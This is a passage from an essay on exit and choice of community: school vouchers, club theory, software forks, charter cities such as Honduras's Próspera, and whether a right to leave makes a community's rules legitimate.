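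The obstacle is political, since the families who would benefit do not yet live in the suburb and cannot vote there, while its homeowners can. These families need allies in a state or national government that can overrule the town. In *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet*, Somin also wants judges to enforce individual rights that make moving easier.

A government can also improve the places where people already live. Suppose one town has $800,000 of taxable property per pupil and another has $200,000. A 1.5 per cent tax raises $12,000 per pupil in the first and $3,000 in the second. An equalising grant of $9,000 per pupil would let the poorer town spend as much at the same tax rate. Its children would benefit even if their parents never moved. But newcomers would be willing to pay more to live there, so tenants might lose part of the gain to higher rents.

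Somin doubts that grants work because, he writes, decades of federal money and court-ordered state subsidies have produced few if any educational gains for the poor. Better evidence contradicts him on the court-ordered subsidies. Jackson, Johnson and Persico (2016) compared children who were at school before and after such orders and followed them into adulthood. Spending 10 per cent more per pupil in all 12 school years raised later wages by about 7 per cent, with larger effects for children from poor families. Grants do less to change who a child's classmates are, which Bayer and colleagues found to matter so much.

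Most people have to move to benefit from a richer place, but most do not go far. The Institute for Family Studies' *Who Moves Where* reports that at 26, about 30 per cent of Americans still live in the census tract where they grew up and 80 per cent live within 100 miles of it. When wages rise in an area, most of the gain goes to people who would have lived there anyway. For most people, therefore, changes in the place where they live matter more than the chance to leave.

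National borders stop more people from moving than any other barrier. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave one's country, but that right does not oblige any other country to let one in. An electrician who earns $4,000 a year in one country might earn $40,000 in another with the same skills, a difference that Somin (2018) and others call a place premium. Writing in Reason, he cites estimates that free migration would roughly double the world's output. The economist Michael Clemens reviewed such estimates in 2011 and found gains in output ranging from 67 to 147 per cent. These estimates assume that a very large share of workers in poor countries would move and become nearly as productive as people in their new country, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a modest change. Still, an extra visa can help one electrician more than any grant to her home town.

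### Somin's reply on behalf of the poor

In *Voting With Your Feet Works for the Poor, Too*, Somin argues that poor people have gained at least as much from foot voting as the rich, though critics often say it serves the rich. He says poor people have more to gain from better jobs and policies because they start out so much worse off. He cites the migration of black Americans out of the South and the poorer families who have moved to Texas for jobs and cheap housing.

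Somin accepts that moving has become harder for poor people. In an essay for the Mercatus Center (2020), he blames zoning and occupational licensing, and he proposes giving more power to towns, since moving to the next town is cheaper than moving to another state. This proposal conflicts with his opposition to zoning, because towns do most of the zoning. He is aware of the problem. Somin (2018) objects to a writer who thought he relied on movers to restrain zoning, and explains that he wants governments to restrain it so that poor people can move.

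Much of this reply is convincing. People often treat the poor as unable to move when a rule or a shortage of homes is stopping them, and the Seattle experiment shows how many would go if they could. But a gain for poor people who move is not a gain for all poor people. In the first version of the two-town example, the 20 people in B were worse off because others could leave and they could not.

The first black families to move north from the South gained a great deal. But Ellora Derenoncourt found in *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) that northern cities became worse places for black children to grow up after large numbers of migrants arrived between 1940 and 1970. She estimates that these changes explain 27 per cent of the present gap in upward mobility between black and white children in the North. White families left for the suburbs, and the cities spent more on policing.

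Millions of black Americans stayed in the South, where most could not vote. Those who moved north probably helped them. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini found that support for civil rights grew in northern counties that received more black migrants, and that members of Congress from those areas did more to promote civil rights. But the people who stayed won the vote through protests in the South and an act of Congress in 1965.

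## Does the idea work better for clubs, schools, online communities and newly founded towns?

Tiebout's idea works least well for existing towns, because people give up so much by moving and hardly anyone can found a new town when the old ones don't suit them. Clubs, schools, online communities and newly founded towns each avoid at least one of these problems. A black family that left Mississippi for Chicago in 1916 gave up its home, its work and most of its relatives, but a family can leave a swimming club without losing any of these.

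### Sharing a swimming pool

James Buchanan set out a theory of clubs in a 1965 article, defining a club as a group of people who share something they can keep outsiders from using. A pair of shoes works best with one owner, and an ideal public good works best when everybody shares it. Buchanan wanted to explain the cases in between, where extra members help pay for the thing they share but eventually crowd one another.

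Suppose a pool costs $20,000 a year and the members split the cost equally. An empty pool would be worth $600 a year to each of them, and every member lowers that value by $2 for everybody.

| Members | Value of the pool to each | Each member's share of the cost | Each member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 | $400 | $100 |
| 80 | $440 | $250 | $190 |
| 100 | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| 125 | $350 | $160 | $190 |
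| 200 | $200 | $100 | $100 |

The club should keep admitting people until the saving from sharing the cost equals the loss from crowding. The 100th member saves each of the others $2.02 and causes each a $2 loss from crowding, so he is just worth admitting. The 101st would save them only $1.98 each. In general, if the pool costs *F* and each member causes every other member a crowding loss of *c*, the best number of members is the square root of *F*/*c*.

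The members could also choose a pool twice as large, which might cost $36,000 and halve the crowding loss to $1 per extra swimmer. It would work best with about 190 members, who would gain $221 each, so the club should build it if it can find that many people. Someone who minds crowding much more, losing $50 per extra swimmer, would want only 20 people in the smaller pool. Buchanan noticed that rich people tend to own private pools while poorer communities share them.

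Dissatisfied members can easily leave a swimming club. If the managers raise the fee by $150 and spend the money on themselves, anyone with a plot of land can open a second pool, charge $200 and attract the members. Members who switch lose at most a joining fee, whereas homeowners in a badly run town lose part of the value of their houses.

Clubs also decide who may join. *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's* argues that Buchanan never meant his theory to complete Tiebout's, because he thought that free movement caused inefficiency. This could happen with the pool. If the club had to accept anyone who paid an equal share, and there was no other pool nearby, people would keep joining until there were 261 members and each gained about a dollar, because they would ignore the crowding they caused, like the people who all moved to one island in the earlier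 example. A club can avoid this by turning newcomers away, and if enough of them are left out they can start another club.

Members can also refuse people out of prejudice. In the 1960s a swimming club in Wheaton, Maryland, would not give a membership form to a black couple who had bought a house nearby. The Supreme Court ruled against the club in 1973, under a civil rights law that the members could not opt out of.

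According to *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of Buchanan's idea, Buchanan wanted to answer Samuelson by showing how people could pay exactly what they wished for shared services without an outside expert needing to know their preferences. He succeeded for services that people can be excluded from, but not for goods such as clean air.

### Chile's market in schools

Schools are more like clubs than streetlights are, and vouchers let families change schools without moving house. In one of the largest voucher experiments, Chile's government began paying public and participating private schools a fixed sum per pupil in 1981. More than 1,000 private schools opened, and the share of pupils in private schools rose by 20 percentage points.

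Hsieh and Urquiola (2003), in *When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?*, used the fact that private schools grew faster in large, urban and wealthy communities than elsewhere. If competition improved teaching, results should have risen most where private schools grew most. Across about 150 municipalities, they found no such improvement in test scores, grade repetition or years of schooling. They did find more sorting, as the better public school pupils left for private schools.

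A school can attract parents by enrolling stronger pupils, without teaching any better. Suppose two schools each have 50 pupils who would score 300 at either school and 50 who would score 200, so both schools average 250. If one school enrols all the strong pupils and the other takes the rest, their averages become 300 and 200. The first school now looks much better to parents, although no pupil has learned more.

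Hsieh and Urquiola's comparison could miss a real improvement if private schools opened mainly where public schools were already getting worse. They tried to allow for earlier trends, but private schools did not open in places chosen at random. EdChoice, an American group that promotes school choice, gives a more favourable account in *What the Latest Data Say About Chile's School Voucher System*, saying that the system has helped pupils learn more and has not made segregation worse.

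Later Chilean results also reflect a change in the rules. In 2008 the government added a larger voucher for poor pupils. To receive it, schools had to agree to test-score targets, stop screening these pupils by past results or family background, and charge them no fees. *The Consequences of Education Voucher Reform in Chile* (Murnane, Waldman and colleagues, 2016) reports that scores then rose and the gap between rich and poor pupils narrowed by about a third in five years. It attributes this mostly to schools having more money and having to account for their results, and attributes few of the gains to poor children changing schools.

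Other economists doubt there was much gain. Benjamin Feigenberg, Rui Yan and Steven Rivkin found in 2019 that the programme did not effectively help the poorest pupils get a good education, according to the Royal Economic Society's *Targeted School Voucher Program Ineffective*. Neither study attributes much improvement to families' freedom to leave. In 2015 Chile went further and began to stop all subsidised schools from selecting pupils, charging top-up fees and making a profit.

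### Better evidence on school choice

Los Angeles provides a cleaner test of competition, because popular schools there admitted pupils by lottery and could not pick them. In 2012 the school district began letting families in some neighbourhoods apply to several nearby public high schools, instead of assigning each child to one. Most of the families were poor and Hispanic, so no school could improve its average results much by attracting richer children.

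Christopher Campos and Caitlin Kearns (2024) compared these neighbourhoods with similar ones that had no such choice. By the sixth year, English scores had risen by 0.16 standard deviations more in the neighbourhoods with choice, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The share of pupils going on to a four-year college rose by about 5 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter. The gains were larger where schools had more competitors.

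David Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Krzysztof Karbownik (2023) studied Florida pupils who stayed in public schools as the state's private-school scholarships expanded. Those whose schools had more private competitors nearby got better test scores and missed fewer days, and poor pupils benefited most. These pupils gained because others could leave. Households that stay in a town can gain in the same way when the town has to charge everyone the same tax.

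Louisiana's private-school vouchers lowered the maths scores of the children who used them by 0.4 standard deviations after a year. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters (2018) estimated this by comparing children who won a lottery for the vouchers with children who lost. The private schools that took part had been losing pupils beforehand, so the vouchers may have filled places that other families were leaving.

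The results suggest that choice improves schools when they have to compete by teaching well. Chile's schools could compete by choosing pupils, and Louisiana's parents may not have known how weak some of the private schools were. These places differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove this. But in each place, officials decided who could open a school, which pupils it could refuse and what parents could find out about it.

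### Copying a project and leaving with it

A family that leaves a school cannot take a share of the building with it. Open-source licences, however, let anyone copy a whole program, so people who disagree with how a software project is run can continue with their own copy under their own rules, which programmers call a fork. The original project keeps all its code, and starting a fork costs almost nothing.

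The possibility of a fork can give people more say. In late 2014 some developers of Node.js, software that runs many websites, thought the company in charge was releasing new versions too slowly, so they forked it as io.js. By September 2015 the two projects had merged under an independent foundation, with procedures much like those of the fork. The managers listened to developers who had shown that they could leave, as Hirschman would have predicted.

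Some forks stay separate. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency whose users' computers jointly keep a record of who owns which coins. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in an investment fund built on Ethereum and took about 3.6 million coins, then worth about $50 million. Most users agreed to alter the record and return the money. A minority thought nobody should ever alter it and kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. Someone who owned 100 coins before the split had 100 on each side afterwards.

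Both groups got the rule they wanted, but the minority could not make other people use its version, and nearly all the developers, businesses and users chose the altered one. Within weeks a Classic coin sold for a dollar or two, while a coin on the altered version sold for about ten. By 2025 the altered version's coin was worth more than a hundred times as much as a Classic coin. Fewer computers protected the old record, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers gained control of it long enough to spend some coins twice.

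### Why people stay on websites they dislike

People use an online forum or social network mainly because others do. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and each gets one cent's worth of enjoyment a day from every other member. Someone opens a new forum with better rules, which are worth $3 a day to each member.

| Members who have already moved | Daily value of staying | Daily value of moving |
|---|---|---|
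| None | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| 200 | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| 350 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| 500 | $5.00 | $8.00 |

If all the members moved, each would get $13 a day instead of $10. But the first to move would get only $3, so everyone stays, even though signing up is free. Once more than 350 have moved, the rest have a reason to follow. Members here need a way to move together as well as free entry and exit.

People can switch online services without losing their contacts if the services connect to one another. Someone who changes email provider, for example, can still write to everyone he knows. Volunteers and organisations run the social network Mastodon on thousands of separate servers, each with its own rules, and people on different servers can follow one another. Users can take their followers with them when they move to a server whose rules they prefer.

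A large company has little reason to connect to its rivals, because its users would then find it easier to leave. The European Union therefore requires the biggest messaging services to let their users exchange messages with users of smaller services that ask for a connection.

### Romer's charter cities

Founding a physical town is harder, because governments already control almost all the land on earth. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries create new jurisdictions. A country would set aside an empty area large enough for a city and write a charter containing the city's basic rules. People and firms would then decide whether to come.

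When a government reforms an existing city, it imposes new rules on residents who never asked for them, and people who profit from the old rules resist. In a new city, everyone would have chosen the rules by moving there. Romer's model for charter cities was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British rule while mainland China stayed poor. He also suggested that a foreign government with trusted courts guarantee and enforce the charter, so that investors would not have to rely on the host government's word.

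### Próspera

Honduras was the first country to try. Its Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow special development regions, and Romer advised the government. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a critical account, reports that opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges. Romer withdrew in September 2012, after officials signed an agreement with a private developer without telling the committee he was supposed to chair. A month later the Supreme Court struck down the law that created the regions. In December Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. All four had opposed the law. Congress passed a new amendment in January 2013.

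This created zones known by their Spanish initials, ZEDE. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), an arbitration ruling in the dispute that followed, describes how they worked. Each zone ran its own administration but remained under national law on sovereignty, defence, elections and passports. A national committee oversaw the zones and appointed a technical secretary to each. According to Tercera Información, the government filled the committee with people the president trusted. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in 2014.

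In 2017 Erick Brimen, an American businessman, and his partners formed a company in Delaware to found a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán. On 29 December the company told the committee that it had secured rights to 188 acres near the village of Crawfish Rock, and the committee approved the zone the same day. The zone is now called Próspera and has its own taxes and bill of rights. Private arbitrators hear its disputes unless the parties choose otherwise, and its charter also allows it to have its own police and prisons. Other investors founded two more zones, including Ciudad Morazán, a settlement of rented homes for factory workers near San Pedro Sula.

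In March 2021 the company and Próspera's technical secretary signed a legal stability agreement promising that the zone's rules would last until 2064, or for ten years after any repeal if that came sooner. In November Xiomara Castro won the presidency after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but the change needed a second vote in the next session, which ended without one (Deloitte, *Legal Alert*, 2024). In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole scheme had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera ZEDE replied that five judges had dissented and that the ruling could not apply to existing rights.

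By then the company had taken Honduras to arbitration at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) under a trade agreement with the United States. The company first demanded almost $10.8 billion. It now wants either its rights restored or $1.63 billion (Mealey's, *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion*, 2026), which is about $150 for every Honduran.

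Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The arbitrators rejected this in February 2025 because the trade agreement requires investors to give up local lawsuits before they can start arbitration. Honduras then raised other objections, including that the company had never set up the zone lawfully. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the arbitrators decided to consider these together with the main claim.

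Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president of Honduras in January 2026. Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026) reports that the country left ICSID in August 2024, which did not end the case, and that its renewed membership took effect on 16 August 2026. His presidency has not revived the zones, which Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still described as legally void in September. Próspera continues to operate, and El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that it was strengthening its hold on land in Roatán. Ortega's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* (2026) reports that in September the head of Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council called for talks on settling the zones' position in line with the court's ruling.

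### Who agreed to the new rules?

People who move to Próspera sign a contract accepting its rules, so their consent is as clear as a club member's. Few citizens of any country have ever signed such a contract.

The villagers of Crawfish Rock did not move anywhere, and they had no vote on the new zone because the constitution required a local vote only where many people lived. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's statement of its case, describes support from local authorities and neighbouring communities in 2018 and 2019. But some villagers feared for their homes, because the ZEDE law let the state expropriate land for a zone. The company has promised not to accept expropriated land.

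Other Hondurans had a stake too, since a firm that moved into the zone would pay less to the national treasury. They consented only through Congress, which passed the law after removing judges who had blocked an earlier version. Supporters can reply that legislators had been elected, that the court later upheld the law and that successive officials promoted the zones abroad. These are good reasons to think the investors acted in good faith, but weaker reasons to think Hondurans had agreed, especially since voters elected a president who opposed the zones in the first election after Próspera opened to investors.

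### Can a country bind itself?

An investor who builds a harbour cannot take it away if the rules change. Suppose she can earn 5 per cent a year safely elsewhere, and believes there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new government will make her harbour worthless. She needs a return of about 10.5 per cent to accept the risk. A government that could convincingly promise to keep the rules would get more harbours on better terms, so a country can gain by limiting its own power to change them.

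Romer's guarantor would have made the promise believable, but no foreign government took on that role in Honduras. Investors relied instead on the constitution, the stability agreement and trade treaties. The Supreme Court has ruled that the constitutional provisions were never valid, and Honduras argues that the stability agreement does not bind it. The company replies that Honduras made these commitments voluntarily, and accuses the Castro government of an "archaic notion of sovereignty" in which a state can break any promise.

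The treaties may be harder to escape. The stability agreement promised only ten years of protection after repeal, but the company claims 50, because Honduras gave that guarantee to Kuwaiti investors and has to treat American investors equally well. If the arbitrators agree, they can award compensation. Honduran voters could still abolish the zones, but the country would have to pay the company.

How much a government must pay for breaking a promise to investors matters as much as whether it is liable. If it owes them what they spent, it is discouraged from breaking promises, but a new government can still afford to change policy. The company's experts instead base their figure on the income the zone would have earned. On that basis, the more ambitious a company's plans, the more the country must pay to change policy, and a government in office for four years could commit its successors for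 fifty.

Other new jurisdictions have lasted because the governments that created them still wanted them. China's leaders opened a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1980, and it grew from a small border town into a city of more than 17 million people. Dubai's ruler set up a financial district in 2004 with its own commercial law and English-speaking judges, and it has thrived. Investors in both places needed to trust only the existing rulers, because no election could bring in a party that had promised to close the zone.

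## Is a right to leave enough to make a community's rules legitimate?

A woman who moves to Próspera signs a contract accepting its rules. If she has a daughter there, the daughter signs nothing, and by the time she is old enough to choose, her friends and perhaps her job are inside the zone. Many supporters of chosen communities would say that the daughter accepts the rules by staying, because she is free to leave. If they are right, a community can be legitimate, meaning entitled to enforce its rules, however strict they are.

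### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known defence of an order built on joining and leaving is the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world, with whatever people they like in it, and go to live there. Those people can also imagine worlds of their own and leave for them.

Nozick asks which worlds would last if people were free to leave them. If a man makes himself king and lives off his subjects, they leave for the same world without him. A community also cannot keep underpaying a useful member. If a doctor is worth $100,000 a year to her neighbours and they give her $60,000, another community gains by offering her $70,000, and a third by offering $80,000. Nozick concludes that people in a lasting world receive roughly what they contribute, unless everyone there agrees on another way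 of sharing.

The nearest real equivalent is a society of many communities, which people can found, join if the members will have them, and leave. Nozick gives three arguments for it:

- People differ. He names 36 of them, including Moses, Gandhi, Elizabeth Taylor and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one community could be best for them all.
- People cannot have every good thing at once, and they choose differently. One person would give up privacy for close neighbours, and another would not.
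- Even if one kind of community were best for everyone, nobody knows enough to design it. People are more likely to find it by trying many and leaving the ones that work badly.

Nozick concludes that anyone may try to build an ideal community, but nobody may force others into it. A community may restrict its members' freedom by banning books, regulating sex or sharing all income equally, and it may refuse to let anyone opt out of these rules and stay. He thinks a national government may not do these things, because members of a small community meet face to face and can own its land together, whereas citizens do not jointly own their country.

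He does not know whether the residents of an ordinary village, with private houses and public streets, are entitled to vote to ban behaviour they find offensive. Most of Tiebout's towns are like this village, so the argument supports a commune's rules more clearly than a suburb's.

### What the fantasy leaves out

Nozick lists four ways in which the real world differs from his model:

1. Nobody can create the neighbours they want, so too few people may want a particular kind of community to fill one.
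2. Communities affect one another, and have to defend themselves and settle disputes.
3. Finding out about other communities and moving to them is costly.
4. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

The fantasy also depends on a rule with no counterpart in real life. Nozick forbids anyone imagining a world to fill it with people whose greatest wish is to live there and obey their creator, because they would be slaves who never left. Real communities cannot invent their members, but they raise children and teach them what to want.

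Nozick also grants that telling people not to join is fairer than telling them to leave. Someone who has spent thirty years in a community has a lot to lose if the others change its rules. He suggests that newcomers insist on a contract promising them compensation if the rules change, which they could use to move away. Children born in the community cannot bargain for such a contract.

His framework therefore needs a central authority to prevent invasions, judge disputes between communities and enforce each person's right to leave. He does not say how people should choose this authority or keep it within its limits. He also believes that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so the authority that protects the right to leave might have to uphold a contract in which someone gives up that right.

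### Two archipelagos

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The liberal archipelago* (2003), which pictures a free society as a set of islands and treats freedom of association as its basic principle. Many liberals would give minority groups special rights but expect them to respect their members' individual rights, as Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. Kukathas would give groups no special rights and let them run themselves illiberally, because members who object can leave.

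He accepts the consequences of this view. In a 1997 essay, *Cultural Toleration*, he conceded that some communities might leave children illiterate, force people into arranged marriages or refuse medical treatment. He also denies that people are less free to leave when they would lose a great deal by leaving. In his view, they mainly need a wider society that will take them in.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined actual islands in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical capitalists another, and people trying to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave doughnuts lying about at work. A united government, UniGov, has these duties:

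- It keeps an army to stop communities from invading one another.
- It makes a community cut its carbon emissions if they endanger others.
- It stops communities from broadcasting to those that do not want to listen.
- It gives free transport to anyone who wants to leave, and destroys any city that tries to hold them back.
- It enforces strict laws on bringing up children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
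- It runs a capital that admits anyone.
- It taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

Alexander writes that UniGov does very little, but it has a long list of duties, and some are bound to cause disputes. The teacher must give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and Christians and atheists would disagree about what that is. Neither group could escape the lesson by moving, so they would have to settle its contents through politics. Alexander also never says who would control UniGov after the wizard. He offers the archipelago as a pure case for comparison and doubts that it could work in practice, partly because there is no empty frontier and so few people move for political reasons.

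### Does staying amount to consent?

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacks the idea that people who stay under a government have silently agreed to obey it. He asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages is free to leave his country. We might as well say, he argues, that a man accepts a ship's captain as his master by remaining on board, although others carried him there asleep and he would drown if he left.

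The sleeper can object that he did not choose to board and that he cannot get off alive. If he had walked aboard knowing the rules, the captain could fairly expect him to obey them in mid-ocean. If he had woken while the ship was still in harbour and stayed for the voyage, he would also have little to complain about. Most people are somewhere between these cases. They were born into their community and could leave it, but they would have to leave their families behind.

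Hume adds that staying can show consent only if a person believes the choice is his, but most people think they owe obedience to the government they were born under. He says the clearest silent consent comes from a foreigner who already knows a country's laws when he settles there. The woman who moved to Próspera fits this description, but her daughter does not.

Another difficulty is that only someone with authority over a place has the right to say "accept our rules or leave". A swimming club has that right because it owns the pool. If a gang tells a shopkeeper that keeping his shop open counts as agreeing to pay $100 a week, he hasn't agreed by staying open. A government that claims authority over people's land because they stayed there is assuming the authority it needs to prove. Nozick's commune avoids this problem because its members own the land jointly, but a town of private homeowners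 does not.

Even if staying is not consent, a right to leave gives members some protection, though it gives the least to those who would lose the most by leaving.

### Women raised to stay

The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the groups that restrict women most also make it hardest for them to leave. She described three obstacles. Girls in these groups often get less schooling than their brothers, so they have fewer ways to earn a living outside. Many marry young, to husbands their parents chose. They also learn from childhood that a good woman serves her family, so leaving may hardly seem possible for someone like them.

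Okin had begun this argument in an essay best known in English as *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* In the Italian edition, *Multiculturalismo e femminismo*, Okin (1997) observes that people form their sense of self at home, a place that defenders of group rights tend to ignore. She cites the elder of a small polygamous Jewish community in Yemen, who said that if its people went to Israel they would lose control of their daughters, wives and sisters. The community's leaders had decided for everyone to stay, partly because leaving might free the women.

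These obstacles also weaken women's influence inside the group because, as Hirschman observed, a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave. If a community's sons can find work in the city and its daughters cannot, the elders have more reason to listen to the sons. The women with the most reason to change the rules or escape them are then the least able to do either.

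Kukathas answers with the example of Fatima, a Muslim woman married to a Malay fisherman, who lives by customs she has never wanted to reject. He considers her free because nobody makes her act against her conscience, even if she could not easily live any other way. This is a good reason not to rescue Fatima. But a neighbour may hate the same customs and stay because she has no money, and an outsider who knows only that both women stay cannot tell which of them accepts the customs.

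### What may a group make leaving cost?

People who leave a close community always lose something, because they lose the closeness itself. The British political philosopher Brian Barry asked in *Culture and Equality* (2001) which losses a group may rightly impose. The table applies his distinctions to a baker's assistant who leaves a strict church.

| What she loses | Why | What the government should do, on Barry's view |
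|---|---|---|
| Worship with the congregation | Leaving the church means giving this up | Nothing, because it cannot replace the loss |
| Friends who stop visiting her | They are free to choose their company | Nothing, because it must respect their freedom |
| Her job, because the bakery's owner belongs to the church | He is using his power over her living to punish her | Forbid it or make him compensate her |

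The distinction is harder to apply when many permitted acts add up to serious harm. A villager may buy bread where he likes, but if a whole village stops buying from one baker on the church's orders, she is ruined. Robert Bear, an American farmer, said that after the Reformed Mennonite Church expelled him, its bishops ordered members, including his wife and children, to shun him, and he could no longer hire workers or get loans. In 1975 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let his lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that religious freedom might not protect shunning that did so much damage to a family and a business.

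The question takes another form among Hutterites, Christian farmers who own all their property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled two men who had joined another church, and the men asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused in 1970 because the men had accepted the colony's rules. A dissenting judge thought that a church could not make rules that in effect prevented its members from changing their religion.

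Suppose a colony has 100 members and land worth $5 million. If each member who left could claim $50,000, twenty departures would force the colony to sell a fifth of its land. If departing members get nothing, a man of 40 who has worked there since boyhood has to start again with no money. A fixed payment of $10,000 would cover several months' rent, and twenty departures would cost the colony $200,000, which it could probably survive.

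Nozick raises the problem of people who owe their community for their education. A community that spends $15,000 a year on twelve years of schooling has spent $180,000 on each pupil. If it can bill those who leave, hardly any 18-year-old will go, but if it can't, it loses money on every departure. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their university degrees, sums that could equal many years' wages, and it stopped enforcing the charge the next year after protests abroad. Communities could avoid the problem by funding schools jointly through a common tax, so that people who left would owe their old community nothing. Nozick could not accept this, because he thinks a state has no right to tax some people to educate others.

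### Children

Like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, a child did not choose to join her community and cannot easily leave it. The adults around her also control what she learns about life elsewhere. Nozick thinks somebody must make sure children know about other ways of life, but he sees why a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He does not resolve this conflict.

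The United States Supreme Court had faced a similar conflict in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and a court had fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school. The Amish are Christians who live apart from modern society, and the fathers feared that high school would draw their children away from the community. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified about what she wanted.

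The Amish let their children choose whether to join the church. They baptise people as adults, usually at around 20, and shun those who leave after baptism but not those who never join. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85 per cent join. Those who join may like the life, or their eight years of school may have prepared them for little else.

Secular parents shape what their children want as surely as Amish parents do, so no family could meet a rule that children must grow up uninfluenced. A more reasonable rule would require that children can read, speak the language of the wider society, know that other communities would accept them, and do not marry before adulthood. Some groups would lose members even under these requirements. That is a loss to the parents, but without these requirements their choice of community would bind their children for life.

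### Who would guard the exits?

Defenders of self-governing groups reply that a government strong enough to look into every home could impose a single way of life on everyone. Kukathas considers many small oppressive communities less dangerous than one large oppressive power, because a small one is easier to escape. Australia's history supports his view. For much of the twentieth century, its governments took Aboriginal children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good. A national inquiry in 1997 estimated that officials removed between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal children between 1910 and 1970.

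Outsiders can also misjudge what they see. Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents. Parekh calls it impractical and dangerous to make minorities reform before they can receive group rights. Okin herself reports that the French government let immigrants bring several wives into the country during the 1980s, then decided to recognise only one wife per husband, and she asks what was supposed to happen to the other wives.

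In April 2008 the authorities in Texas removed more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after a telephone call that turned out to be a hoax. The state's Supreme Court found that the evidence did not justify taking them all, and most were home within about two months. Removing every child was wrong, but some of the abuse was real, and it would also have been wrong to leave the ranch alone. In 2011 a jury sentenced the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, to life in prison for sexually assaulting two girls he had taken as wives.

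The danger of a central power is a strong reason to make it act through courts, on evidence about particular people, and under rules that bind majorities and minorities alike, but a weaker reason to do without one. If no outside authority can enforce the right to leave a community, its most powerful members decide who may go. Courts that act only on complaints would also miss young children, who cannot make them, so a teacher or doctor from outside the community has to see every child from time to time.

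### What a realistic right to leave requires

Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, examines a right of exit that depends partly on the group, the surrounding society and the status of the person leaving. For an ordinary member with little money or influence, it would require at least the following:

- somewhere that has to admit her, like the capital in Alexander's archipelago
- enough schooling to earn a living there, and knowledge that it exists
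- a minimum age for marriage, and an outside court to decide who keeps the children
- some money to start with, and protection from punitive debts or the loss of her job
- police and a refuge if her family threatens her
- no enforceable contract that gives up the right to leave for good

Courts in many countries already apply something close to the last condition. They may order a singer who breaks a contract to pay damages, but they will not order her to perform.

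A common government that met these conditions could be much smaller than a modern state. It would not need to run pensions, plan towns or set most taxes, and communities could differ widely in religion, property and daily life. But the government would need courts, police, some control over schools and a tax to pay for them, which is more than Nozick's minimal state provides.

Competition among communities would not supply schooling or leaving payments, because a community loses fewer people if it does not educate its daughters and gives nothing to people who leave. People therefore have to decide through politics how much schooling every child receives and how large the leaving payment is, as they do for the other rules that moving depends on.

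Under such rules, a community has a strong claim on an adult who joined knowing what it demanded. Its claim on the daughter born in Próspera is weaker, even if she has the schooling and money to leave. She may love the place and object to one of its laws, and her staying shows only that the law is not bad enough to drive her out. Letting her vote on the law would give the community a better answer to her objection than telling her she is free to leave.
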